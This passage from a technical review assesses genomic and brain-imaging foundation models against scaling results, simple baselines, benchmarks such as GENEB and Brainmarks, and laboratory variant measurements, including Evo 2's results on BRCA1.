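Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) tried another way to reduce computation in *dnaHNet*. Their model reads single letters and learns to group them into chunks. A small network turns each letter into a list of numbers, and the model tends to place a boundary between neighbouring letters whose lists differ strongly. A second stage groups these chunks into larger ones of about six letters each. The main network then processes a sequence about a sixth as long, which reduces the number of comparisons about 36-fold, and another small network turns its output into predictions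 for single letters.

The boundaries tended to follow codons. Inside genes, the first stage placed a boundary at 6.5% of first codon letters, 42.6% of second letters and 58.4% of third letters. Shah and colleagues had set a target of three letters per chunk to match the length of a codon, but the model learned where codons begin without being given their positions.

To measure scaling, they trained more than 100 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted

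PPL = A · C^(−α)

to the best ones at each budget, where PPL is the perplexity on test data and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The exponent α was 0.06 for dnaHNet, 0.04 for StripedHyena 2 and 0.01 for transformers. The last figure happens to equal the one that Lane and colleagues found for fMRI, but theirs relates squared error to the amount of data, so the two have nothing to do with each other.

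Ten times the compute multiplies the perplexity by 10^(−α). Because H is the logarithm of the perplexity, it also takes a fixed number of bits, 3.32 · α, off the uncertainty about each letter:

| Design | Exponent | Perplexity after ten times the compute | Gain per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| dnaHNet | 0.06 | 13% lower | 0.20 bit |
| StripedHyena 2 | 0.04 | 9% lower | 0.13 bit |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 2% lower | 0.03 bit |

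So dnaHNet's advantage over StripedHyena 2 grows by about 0.07 bit for every tenfold increase in compute. The true gain may be smaller, because both exponents are rounded to one significant digit. Shah and colleagues report that dnaHNet's lead in perplexity grew from 0.078 to 0.118 when compute rose 7.5-fold. If the perplexity was around 3, which is plausible for DNA, exponents of exactly 0.06 and 0.04 would have widened the lead to about 0.18. Exponents of 0.055 and 0.044, which round to the same values, would have widened it to about 0.13, much closer to the reported 0.118.

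Shah and colleagues also calculate that StripedHyena 2 would need 3.75 times as much compute to match their best model. That is a worthwhile saving, but the calculation extends the StripedHyena 2 curve beyond the amounts of compute they tested.

Compute in the experiment ranged from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a twentyfold range. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, estimate that the largest Evo 2 model took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, 28,000 times the top of that range. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because it has no floor. A model that starts at 1.5 bits and improves by 0.2 bit per tenfold increase would predict every letter of every genome perfectly after seven or eight such increases.

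The data were also much easier to handle than a human genome. All the sequences came from bacteria and archaea and were at most 8,192 letters long. These organisms pack their genes closely together and lack most of the distant switches that make human DNA hard to model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the design would behave on more complex genomes.

### The entropy objection

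The most fundamental doubt about all these models is that DNA may be close to unpredictable. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) argue that DNA's high entropy keeps models from learning much from the letters alone, and they designed an experiment to show it.

The experiment used three groups of five transformers, one trained on English Wikipedia and two on plant genomes. Each model had 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and learned to fill in hidden tokens while training on about 5 billion tokens. Models within a group received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random starting values of their parameters. One DNA group used tokens of six letters, and the other used common strings of varying length.

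A model that assigns equal probability to each of 4,096 tokens has an uncertainty of 12 bits per token. Rochkoulets and colleagues measured how far the models' predictions departed from this baseline. The departure was more than 10 bits for text, about 3 for DNA split into strings of varying length, and less than 1 for DNA split into six-letter tokens. With six-letter tokens, the model's uncertainty therefore averaged more than 1.8 bits per letter, out of a possible 2.

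The DNA models' predictions also differed from each other. When the researchers kept only the most probable tokens, these differed between DNA models but were similar between text models. With all tokens included, the DNA models' predictions matched about as well as the text models' did, but only because the DNA models all spread their probability almost evenly. The lists of numbers that represent individual tokens also varied more between DNA models than between text models. For a typical token, two text models shared 54% of its ten nearest neighbours, and two DNA models shared about 40%.

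A final test measured which parameters the data constrain most strongly. In the text models, these were mainly in the layers that relate tokens to one another. In the DNA models, they were in the layer that represents each token separately. The DNA models may therefore have been learning which tokens are common, but little about how they fit together.

This account is convincing for small models and average DNA. The text models had the same size and training, so the difference has to come from the data. But an average over all positions is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the few that evolution has preserved. If those make up 5% of a genome and a model cuts its uncertainty about them from 2 bits to 1, the average improves by only 0.05 bit, and the predictions still look nearly flat. Rochkoulets and colleagues did not score conserved regions separately, so their experiment could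 easily miss this kind of learning.

It also gives multi-species training little chance to work. When a mutation breaks an important gene, its carriers tend to die out, so related species have the same DNA letters where they matter and differ elsewhere. A model can learn this pattern if its training data contain many versions of the same gene. The plant models trained on about six billion letters, roughly the length of two human genomes, going through them five times. By the usual estimate, the largest Evo 2 model used about 800,000 times as much compute as each plant model, and its training data covered species from across all of life.

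Evo 2 distinguishes the DNA letters that matter, which a model that had learned only which tokens are common would not do. When Brixi and colleagues changed letters around the starts of genes in many species, altering the start codon sharply lowered the probability the model gave the sequence. Inside genes, changing either of the first two letters of a codon lowered it more than changing the third, which often leaves the protein the same. Deleting parts of essential RNA genes also had far more effect than deleting DNA between genes.

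However, training on many species is not enough by itself. *RAGenome* (Marin, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which NT-MS, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on data from more than 850 species, barely beat chance at telling harmful human variants from harmless ones. So the objection still partly holds for models of that size. Learning from DNA letters seems to require very large resources, but Evo 2 suggests that this requirement can be met.

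### Learning from examples in the input

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without changing their parameters. Some researchers attribute this ability, called in-context learning, to special properties of human language. Breslow and colleagues tested for it in Evo 2, whose training data contain no human language.

They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. One rule flips every bit and then sets the first half to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. For Evo 2, they wrote the bits as two randomly chosen DNA letters and separated the examples with a third. For Qwen3, a family of language models trained on text, they did the same with digits. Each model received between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and had to apply it to a new string. Only a completely correct answer counted.

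Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples for both the Evo 2 and Qwen3 models. With 128 examples, the Evo 2 models with 7 and 40 billion parameters got more than 40% right, and the best Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, got about 35% right. Always giving the most common answer in the examples did much worse. The two largest models had used similar amounts of compute, so the comparison is reasonably fair in terms of compute.

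On this skill, Qwen3 kept improving up to its largest version. Evo 2 improved sharply between 1 and 7 billion parameters but hardly changed at 40 billion, even though the 40-billion model was also trained on almost four times as much data.

The two models also did well on different kinds of rules. Evo 2 was better at operations on the whole string, such as flipping every bit (62.5% against 0%). Qwen3 was better at counting, such as checking whether zeros outnumbered ones, and at some simple shifts. Each rule had only eight trials, so a single trial changes a score by 12.5 points and small differences are not meaningful.

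Qwen3 failed mostly at copying a string in this format, though it copies without trouble when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. The test resembles Evo 2's training data, which consists entirely of long runs of a few repeated symbols. The result therefore doesn't show that a DNA model reasons better than a language model, and Breslow and colleagues present it as proof that in-context learning exists in Evo 2, not as a ranking.

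Even so, the finding supports one part of Steinhardt's view, that models trained on natural data develop abilities nobody designed. It also shows that Evo 2 uses its context, since 128 examples take up about 2,200 letters. It is unclear whether the ability is useful in biology. Breslow and colleagues report that examples also helped Evo 2 recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, but most of their evidence comes from artificial puzzles.

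### Retrieval as an alternative to size

Evo 2 has to learn from trillions of letters of DNA which parts of the genome have been preserved by evolution. Marin and colleagues give their model, RAGenome, that information directly. For each stretch of human DNA, RAGenome looks up the matching stretches from up to 89 other vertebrates in an existing alignment, a table that lines up corresponding letters across species. Some of the model's layers process each species' sequence separately, and others add information from all the other species to the representation of the human sequence.

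Earlier models of this kind could take in only about 128 letters, partly because they processed every cell of the alignment. Marin and colleagues found that 73% of those cells are gaps, where a species has nothing that corresponds to the human DNA. They dropped the gaps and capped the number of retrieved letters at 80,000, which allowed a context length of 13,312.

The model was tested on two tasks, finding genes and telling harmful genetic variants from harmless ones. Gene finding means labelling each DNA letter by its role, such as lying within a coding segment of a gene or at the segment's boundary. Its score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect labelling. The variant task uses the ClinVar archive, and its score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

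| Model | Parameters | Context length | Uses an alignment | Gene finding | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN-Star | 200 million | 128 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| RAGenome | 168 million | 13,312 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| HyenaDNA | 7 million | 1 million | No | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| NT-MS | 2.5 billion | 5,994 | No | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | 1 million | No | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In predicting the effects of variants, retrieval easily makes up for a model's smaller size. RAGenome beats an Evo 2 model with 40 times as many parameters. It trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours, while Marin and colleagues estimate that the Evo 2 model took more than a million. GPN-Star does even better with a context of only 128 letters, so this task seems to depend almost entirely on what evolution has preserved at and near the changed letter.

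Gene finding is different because the two ends of a gene's coding parts can lie thousands of letters apart. RAGenome's gene-finding score rose from 0.47 to 0.52 when its context grew from 1,024 to 4,096 letters, and from 0.54 to 0.57 when it grew to 13,312. Each step also added training, so Marin and colleagues also tested finished versions of the model, varying only the input length. Scores again improved with longer inputs, which is some of the clearest evidence that a genomic model uses letters thousands of positions away.

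A long context doesn't make up for a lack of training, though. HyenaDNA accepts a million letters of DNA but has the worst gene-finding score in the table. Evo 2 has the best score by a wide margin, so larger models still do better on tasks that depend on gene structure.

Because RAGenome relies on retrieval, it needs an alignment whenever it runs, so it can't handle a sequence without known relatives, such as a newly designed gene. Marin and colleagues have tested it only on human DNA. They trained only one size of model, so nobody knows how the effect of retrieval changes with model size.

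Changing how a model reads DNA letters can also make up for its smaller size on some tests. *HGDNA* (2026) describes a 30-million-parameter model that reads overlapping groups of letters. It averaged 71.8 on GUE, a collection of tests on mostly short sequences, about 3 points above a 500-million-parameter model.

### How much of the data models need

If most DNA is unpredictable and much of the rest is repetitive, a model may not need to train on all of it. Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, tested this on five combinations of training data and model, using models with 6.6 million to 500 million parameters. After each pass through the data, their program calculates the share of predicted tokens in each sequence that the model got right. It then removes the sequences whose share is above a chosen threshold, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from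 them.

This cut the amount of DNA processed by 3% to 96%, usually with little loss on later tasks and sometimes with a small gain. In one setting, a model with 117 million parameters scored 70.5 on GUE when the program cut processing by 77%. When Satter and colleagues instead removed the same share of sequences at random before training, the score was 68.1. Choosing the sequences therefore helped, but removing three-quarters of the data at random did surprisingly little harm.

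They also tried the reverse, removing sequences in which the model got every scored token wrong. So many sequences met this condition at some point that processing fell by 55%, which fits the entropy objection well. But the score was only 68.5, worse than after removing a larger amount of easy DNA. Removing the hardest sequences should have been harmless or even helpful if they were pure noise, so the model was evidently still learning something from DNA it could not yet predict.

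The 96% figure refers to the amount of processing, not the number of different sequences. The model processes every sequence at least once before the program removes any. With 117 million parameters, training would normally take 47 passes, so one pass is only about 2% of the total, and much of the saving comes from skipping repeat passes.

For the same reason, the method would save almost nothing on Evo 2, which was trained on about one pass through its data. A developer at that scale would have to decide which sequences to drop before training on them, and the results from removing sequences at random suggest that even a crude choice might reduce performance only slightly. But those results come from small models, and other researchers have found that some models do nearly as well on the same benchmarks without any pretraining.

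## Benchmark comparisons with simple baselines

A scaling curve shows whether a model improves with more data or a larger network, but not whether a much simpler method would have done just as well. This matters when people can't do the task themselves. The fair comparison is then with the simplest conventional method, which is also what an expert with ordinary software would probably use.

Researchers use two kinds of baseline. One is a conventional method, such as functional connectivity for fMRI. The other is the foundation model's network without pretraining, which shows how much pretraining contributed.

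### Brainmarks

Lane and colleagues published the Brainmarks benchmark together with CortexMAE. Earlier groups had often tested their fMRI models on the same datasets, but each had selected people and prepared scans in its own way, so nobody could compare the scores. Brainmarks applies the same procedure to CortexMAE, six earlier foundation models and a functional connectivity baseline. To compute the baseline, Lane and colleagues average the scan's signal within each of 400 brain regions, correlate every pair of regions, and use the resulting 79,800 correlations in place of a model's embedding.

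Six of the tests use a linear probe to predict lasting facts about a person, such as a diagnosis, from five to seven minutes of scanning at rest. The other two concern what a person was doing or looking at during a sixteen-second clip. For these, Lane and colleagues use a more flexible probe that can learn which parts of the clip to rely on.

| Test | Labelled examples | Connectivity baseline | Three versions of CortexMAE |
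|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 826 people | 59.8% | 60.4 to 62.0% |
| ADHD | 430 people | 57.0% | 56.8 to 59.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 410 people | 58.6% | 61.6 to 64.3% |
| Parkinson's disease | 662 people | 58.0% | 58.8 to 61.4% |
| Age (four groups) | 560 people | 45.6% | 44.2 to 53.4% |
| Sex | 584 people | 81.9% | 71.2 to 87.4% |
| Task (21 conditions) | about 28,000 clips | 82.4% | 96.2 to 98.9% |
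| Object seen (24 categories) | about 43,000 clips | 7.4% | 27.5 to 31.0% |

Diagnosis scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on controls. Guessing therefore gives 50% even when most of the people are healthy.

On the four diagnoses, CortexMAE beats the baseline by about two points on average. Eleven of its twelve scores are above the baseline, which hints at a real lead, but the twelve results are far from independent because the three versions were tested on the same people. The ranking of the earlier models changed from one diagnosis to the next. Lane and colleagues conclude that the foundation models struggle to beat the baseline reliably, which is fairly credible coming from a group with its own model to promote.

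The models clearly beat the baseline at identifying mental states. The best version of CortexMAE correctly identified about 99% of the task clips, compared with just over 82% for the baseline. An earlier model, BrainHarmonix-F, also did much better than the baseline, with 94.4% accuracy on tasks and 23.8% on objects. The baseline's 7.4% on objects is hardly better than always naming the most common category.

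### Why diagnoses and mental states give different results

Sample size explains part of the difference. Only about 94 of the 410 people in the Alzheimer's test are patients. Lane and colleagues average over 100 random divisions into training and test groups, which removes the luck of the division but not the luck of who joined the dataset. When two methods classify the same n people, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

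√(d / n),

where d is the share of people whom only one of the methods classifies correctly. If d is a quarter, which is a guess, the standard error for the autism test is 1.7 points, about as large as the lead. Establishing a two-point lead would take around 2,500 people. The clip tests have far more examples and much larger leads, though all the test clips for seen objects come from a single volunteer, so another person's brain could easily give a different score.

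Tasks also change brain activity strongly, and the experimenter knows exactly which task a volunteer was doing. A diagnosis, by contrast, is a clinician's judgement, and the condition may leave only a faint trace in brain activity recorded during a few minutes of rest. The Parkinson's test compares patients with people who may be in an early stage of the disease, which makes the difference even smaller.

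However, the network's lead on mental states comes partly from a weak baseline. A sixteen-second clip contains sixteen brain images, far too few to estimate 79,800 correlations well. Correlations also leave out which regions were more active on average, an obvious clue to what someone is looking at. Lane and colleagues tested a better baseline in a side experiment. They attached the probe near the network's input, before the transformer layers, and it identified 15.2% of the objects. That is about twice the connectivity baseline's score and half the full network's. Against this baseline, the full network leads by about 15 points instead of 24.

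Tests of lasting traits, such as sex and age, have a different weakness, because a model can score well on them without using brain activity. The version of CortexMAE trained on unstandardised recordings did no better than guessing on mental states, but it still identified people's sex with 79% accuracy (88% for the normal version) and their age group with 40% (48% for the normal version). It was presumably using anatomy, which affects the constant brightness of the image.

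Anatomy probably also helped the voxel version, which did best on age and Alzheimer's disease. It could sort people aged 36 and over into age groups even though it was pretrained only on people aged 22 to 35.

### What a fair retest would need

A fair retest of the diagnoses would need several thousand people from many hospitals, with some hospitals used only for testing. Researchers would have to match patients and controls for age, sex and head movement. Movement is a particular concern because patients often move more in the scanner than controls, and Lane and colleagues did not statistically remove its effects from the scans in the four diagnosis datasets.

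The retest would also need stronger baselines. One could use cortical thickness from a structural scan, and another could use each region's activity as well as the correlations. A model that beat both would probably have found something useful in brain activity.

Developers should also be allowed to fine-tune their models on the labelled examples. Lane and colleagues kept the models' parameters frozen to isolate the effect of pretraining and to run every test with little compute. They also didn't apply the noise-removal steps designed for particular models. Both choices make the comparison cleaner, but the results could understate how well a model would work in practice.

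### GENEB

Genomic models have a much larger benchmark. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, tested 40 models, none of them their own, on 100 classification tasks in 13 categories. A typical task is to recognise promoters, or splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene. Ledneva and colleagues apply a linear probe to each model's embeddings, averaged over all positions in a sequence. They score the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

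MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. Guessing gives about 0 and a perfect set of answers gives 1. A program that calls every sequence negative also gets 0, even if its accuracy is 95% because only 5% of the sequences are positive.

Ledneva and colleagues found that larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and score. The correlation was statistically significant in 11 of the 13 categories, ranging from 0.35 for DNA methylation (chemical tags on the DNA letters) to 0.59 for histone modifications (tags on the proteins that DNA winds around). It was weaker and not significant in the other two, which were telling species apart and predicting which DNA is accessible to other molecules.

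A rank correlation measures how consistently larger models score higher, but not by how much. Models with more than a billion parameters scored on average only 0.075 higher than models with fewer than 200 million, on a benchmark where the average model scores 0.49.

Ledneva and colleagues also found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. In one, MutBERT, with 86 million parameters, scored 0.110 higher than a model with 537 million. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model, but these cases are exceptions. The 36 models form 630 pairs, and if half of those pairs differ at least fivefold in size, the smaller model won about 8% of the time.

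### Why the rankings change

Model rankings in GENEB depend heavily on the category, partly because the models trained on different DNA. The first Evo model is one of the largest in the benchmark but among the weakest in several categories, because it never trained on DNA from animals, plants and other complex organisms, which are the main focus of 12 of the 13 categories. Excluding Evo raises the overall correlation between model size and score from 0.57 to 0.69.

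The effect of training data also varies between tasks. Ledneva and colleagues compared six pairs of similar models, one trained on DNA from many species and the other on human DNA alone. The multi-species models scored 0.076 higher on accessible DNA but 0.025 lower on recognising viruses.

Training on laboratory measurements made a larger difference on some tasks. Enformer, a 2021 sequence-to-function model with 252 million parameters, scored highest at predicting where regulatory proteins bind, with 0.698. The runner-up, which was trained on DNA letters and has about a billion parameters, scored 0.647. Enformer probably had an advantage because its training data included the same kinds of measurement as the test. It also scored highest at recognising enhancers.

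The results also depend on the number of labelled examples. The average score fell from 0.49 with all the labels to 0.25 with about ten examples, and the best model changed in 8 of the 13 categories. A laboratory with few labels therefore can't assume that the best overall model will be the best for its data.

All 40 entrants are foundation models, so GENEB doesn't show whether any of them is better than a conventional program or an untrained network.

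### Models without pretraining

*Genomic Foundationless Models* (Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained genomic models with copies whose parameters still had their random starting values. An untrained copy can still learn from the labelled examples during fine-tuning. If it then does as well as the pretrained model, pretraining added nothing for that task.

Across 52 tasks, the untrained copies did surprisingly well. Those that processed DNA one letter at a time often matched or beat larger pretrained models that used multi-letter tokens. Pretraining helped models with multi-letter tokens more than it helped single-letter models.

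A likely reason is that these tokens make the task harder. An untrained network treats AACGTT and AACGTA as no more alike than any other two tokens, although they differ by only one letter. Pretraining may mostly teach the network how its tokens are related, which a network that reads single letters doesn't have to learn.

In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) tested three networks on the 28 datasets of GUE, which contain mostly short sequences. DNABERT-2, a transformer with multi-letter tokens, averaged 66.9 with pretraining and 46.0 without it (MCC multiplied by 100). Pretraining made almost no difference to ConvNova, a small convolutional network that reads single letters, which scored 61.1 with it and 61.3 without it. When ConvNova was given multi-letter tokens, its score fell to 49.7 even with pretraining, which fits the idea that the tokens are part of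 the problem. DNABERT-2 and ConvNova also differ in size and design, so tokens may not fully explain the difference in their results.

The pretrained DNABERT-2 still had the best average, 5.6 points above ConvNova, which was not pretrained. Nearly three-quarters of that lead comes from five datasets about where regulatory proteins bind to human DNA. DNABERT-2 averaged 70 on those datasets and ConvNova averaged 47. On the other 23 datasets, DNABERT-2's lead averages only 1.8 points.

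Other experiments show that the value of pretraining depends on the task and the model. *DNAZEN* (2025) reports that starting from pretrained weights helped with splice sites and with protein binding in mice, but not with most histone modifications. Satter and colleagues found that skipping pretraining badly hurt models with multi-letter tokens but hurt HyenaDNA, which reads single letters, much less. The problem extends beyond DNA. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), untrained copies of the models won 53 of 183 comparisons.

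Vishniakov and colleagues also found that the seven models responded only weakly to mutations known to cause disease. This may not hold for newer models. The study first appeared in December 2024, before Evo 2, which ranked harmful variants above harmless ones 80% of the time in the comparison with RAGenome.

### Small models pretrained on the task's own data

In *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining*, Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully (2025) tried a compromise that takes little compute. They trained a convolutional network to fill in hidden DNA letters in 4,780 sequences from a gene-finding dataset, without using the labels. Then they fine-tuned it on gene finding and three other tasks from the BEND benchmark.

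| Task | Trained from scratch | Self-pretrained | Best model pretrained on genomes | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene finding | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Accessible DNA | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Histone modifications | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| DNA methylation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The gene-finding score is the MCC. The others are ranking probabilities, as in the ClinVar comparison, so guessing scores 0.5.

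Self-pretraining helped most with gene finding, where the ordinary network still did worse even when trained for longer. On methylation, the self-pretrained network did better with a quarter of the labels than the ordinary one did with all of them. On every task except gene finding, the self-pretrained network came close to or beat the best genome-pretrained model.

Gene finding is the exception because labels must follow an order along the sequence. When Mupparapu and colleagues added a layer that learns which labels can follow which, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.64, nearly matching the 0.68 of the much larger NT-MS.

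Augustus, a conventional program that uses a statistical model of how genes are laid out, beats them all. Evo 2's 0.81 in the RAGenome comparison appears to come from the same test, though scores for other models differ slightly between the two studies. If the scores are comparable, even a model as large as Evo 2 has only just caught up on this task with a program from 2003, although it can do many things that Augustus cannot.

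### Are the tests too easy or too short?

Supporters of large genomic models can reply that these tests barely use the models' strengths. GUE sequences are only 70 to 1,000 letters long, and many of the tasks depend on short patterns that a convolutional network detects easily. Ledneva and colleagues acknowledge that few GENEB tasks require more than 10,000 letters. A model designed to use distant switches has no advantage when the test sequence leaves them out. In BEND's gene-finding task, which uses sequences of up to 14,000 letters, pretraining and model size both help a lot.

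The argument that the tests are too easy is weaker. On 28 of GENEB's 100 tasks, the average score is below 0.35, and the best model for DNA methylation reaches only 0.44. Easy tests may also have helped the foundation models in the past. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* that earlier favourable evaluations used relatively simple datasets.

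Pretrained models can also outperform good conventional models. Some cancers involve gene fusions, in which two genes break and join together. According to *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*, classifiers using embeddings from Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2 identified the breakpoints with 96.7% and 92.0% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for a specialised network. Nucleotide Transformer needed about 2,600 labelled examples to reach 95% of its best performance, while the specialised network needed more than 14,000. Needing fewer labels is an advantage in biology, where each label may require an experiment.

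### What frozen models may hide

GENEB could also underestimate models because it keeps them frozen. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, measured how much of a model's fine-tuned performance a simple probe can recover:

recovery = 100% × (score of the frozen model with a probe) / (score after fine-tuning).

For four models, recovery was 95 to 100% on promoters but 60 to 88% on splice sites. This makes sense because promoters have a distinctive mix of letters over a long stretch, while a splice site depends on a few letters at one exact position. If the embeddings are averaged over 400 positions, any two positions make up only 0.5% of the average. Splice sites remained harder when Datta and colleagues combined the positions in other ways.

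Ledneva and colleagues checked that more flexible probes gave similar rankings. But those probes can't recover information lost in averaging, so GENEB probably understates how much models encode about precise positions. Brainmarks may have a similar problem with diagnoses, because it averages a model's outputs over all patches.

Low recovery doesn't show that the missing knowledge was in the pretrained model, because fine-tuning also teaches the network new things from the labels. In tests by Karpinsky and colleagues, ConvNova scored 86 on splice sites without any pretraining, so much of a good fine-tuned score can come from the labels alone. Datta and colleagues have better evidence from probing the intermediate layers and changing single letters in the sequence, which suggests that the frozen models contain some of the local signal. Most of their fine-tuned scores come from other publications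 with different set-ups, so the recovery percentages are approximate.

### Orvieto's case against methods borrowed from language

Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, blames the methods. He argues that scientists copied language researchers, who had made steady progress by scaling up the transformer, but that the transformer was designed for text and most DNA is nothing like well-edited text. He says foundation models have become more versatile, but older supervised methods can still predict more accurately with a fraction of the resources if they have enough training data. He bases this on Tang and colleagues' finding that probing pretrained DNA models offered no substantial advantage over older methods.

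He proposes designing networks around the data, perhaps starting from newer memory-based designs such as Mamba, which carry a running summary along the sequence. Blekhman (2026), in *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics*, reports that Alex Lu gives similar reasons for thinking DNA differs from language. DNA has no obvious words or sentences, and its working parts are sparse and far apart. The high entropy that Rochkoulets and colleagues measured would be another reason.

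GENEB gives Orvieto's case mixed support. Larger models tend to score higher on it, which counts against the idea that scaling has stopped working. But the gain is modest, and size may explain only part of it, because the larger models also differ in their training data and design.

The evidence on transformers is less favourable to Orvieto. In GENEB, a transformer with 500 million parameters scored 0.550, while a Mamba model of similar size, with similar training data and the same type of tokens, scored 0.419. The Mamba model scored 0.124 higher than the transformer on accessible DNA. This is a weak test of the Mamba design, because it includes only one Mamba model, which was built for circular pieces of DNA. In the scaling experiments, transformers were worse than convolutional designs at predicting the next letter. Orvieto's laboratory develops alternatives to transformers, but he admits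 that such alternatives have so far brought only minor improvements on biological benchmarks. He wants biologists to help design harder benchmarks.

Enformer is better evidence for designing models around biology. It beat much larger models on regulatory tasks after training on laboratory measurements, which have no close counterpart in language modelling. But it combines convolutions with a transformer, so its success isn't evidence against transformers. It suggests that changing a model's training data may help more than replacing its architecture.

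## Genome models checked against laboratory measurements

Most of the benchmarks in the last section test whether a model can recognise known parts of a genome. Doctors and biologists more often need to know what happens when a DNA letter changes. For some variants, laboratories can make the change in living cells and measure the result. These measurements provide labels that depend very little on expert opinion, so they are a good check on models meant to predict the effects of variants.

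### Scoring a variant without labels

A genomic language model can score a variant even if it has only learned to predict letters. Researchers compute the probability of the sequence twice, with the usual letter and with the changed one, and subtract:

score = log₂ P(changed sequence) − log₂ P(usual sequence)

A strongly negative score means the change makes the sequence much less likely. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so a low probability suggests the change may be harmful.

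As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a model gives the usual letter at one position in a gene, A, a probability of 0.90 and gives G a probability of 0.02. Swapping A for G lowers the score by log₂(0.90/0.02) = 5.5 bits. In a model that reads from left to right, the swap also changes the predictions for the letters that follow. If the probabilities of the next three letters fall from 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.85, their product falls from 0.504 to 0.255, which lowers the score by another 1.0 bit. The variant's score is then −6.5, meaning that the model gives the changed sequence about 1/90 of the probability of the usual one. If a swap elsewhere replaces a letter with a probability of 0.30 by one with a probability of 0.25 and doesn't change the predictions for later letters, its score is only −0.3.

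The score ranks variants but doesn't show which tissue a variant affects, or whether it raises or lowers a gene's activity. A change can also be rare because that kind of mutation seldom happens. Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, estimate this effect from stretches of DNA where selection appears to be absent and correct their scores for it, which improved most of their results. No correction helps much with diseases that begin late in life, because selection acts only weakly on them.

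### Evo 2 on BRCA1 and other human variants

Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to score human variants in this way. The only human genome in its training data is the reference genome, so the model had to learn which changes are harmful mainly from differences between species.

The best test of genome models concerns the gene BRCA1. According to NVIDIA's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2*, BRCA1 encodes a protein that repairs damaged DNA, and some of its variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The labels come from a 2018 experiment by Findlay and colleagues, who made thousands of single-letter changes to BRCA1 in human cells. These cells die without a working copy of the gene, so variants that broke it disappeared from the dish.

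Brixi and colleagues also tested Evo 2 on SpliceVarDB, a collection of variants with laboratory-confirmed effects on splicing, and on the clinical archive ClinVar. The table shows how Evo 2 ranked against other models that weren't trained on the labels.

| Variants | Source of labels | Number | Evo 2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1, coding, single letters | Laboratory | 2,077 | Strong, with no claim to first place |
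| BRCA1, noncoding, single letters | Laboratory | 1,125 | First |
| Splicing, inside and between coding segments | Laboratory | 4,950 | First |
| ClinVar, coding, single letters | Clinical | 14,319 | Fourth and fifth (larger and smaller model) |
| ClinVar, coding, insertions and other changes | Clinical | 1,236 | First |
| ClinVar, noncoding, single letters | Clinical | 34,761 | First |
| ClinVar, noncoding, insertions and other changes | Clinical | 3,894 | First |

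Three specialised models beat Evo 2 on ClinVar's single-letter changes in coding DNA. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, predicts the effect of missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. ESM-1b is a language model for protein sequences. GPN-MSA, by Benegas, Albors and colleagues, compares aligned genomes from many species and takes only a few hours to train. AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA can't score insertions and deletions, so Evo 2 had weaker competition on those variants. Evo 2's ability to score every type of variant is still a practical advantage, since a patient could have any type.

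Evo 2 beat every other model on BRCA1's coding and noncoding variants combined, and did similarly well on BRCA2, a related cancer gene. This is good evidence that a model can learn something medically relevant from DNA sequences alone.

Brixi and colleagues then trained a small network on Evo 2's embeddings and the BRCA1 labels. On 779 variants kept out of training, it ranked a damaging variant above a less damaging one 95% of the time. On coding variants it did so 94% of the time, more often than AlphaMissense and all the other models, but it had been trained on measurements of the same gene and they had not. The result suggests that laboratories could measure some of a gene's variants and use a model to predict the rest, but it provides little evidence about genes that nobody has measured.

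Overall scores can also overstate the skill of a model that has mostly learned which types of variant are dangerous. A mutation that cuts a protein short is usually worse than one between genes, and a simple rule can capture that. The Arc Institute's one-year review, *Evo 2*, describes a test by Jiang and colleagues on domesticated animals. Evo 2 had a ranking probability of 0.921 when the harmful and harmless variants differed in type, and 0.844 when the researchers matched the types. Evo 2 kept most of its skill after the matching, but the lower figure is more relevant to a breeder or doctor, who already knows the type.

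### Clinical labels and circular tests

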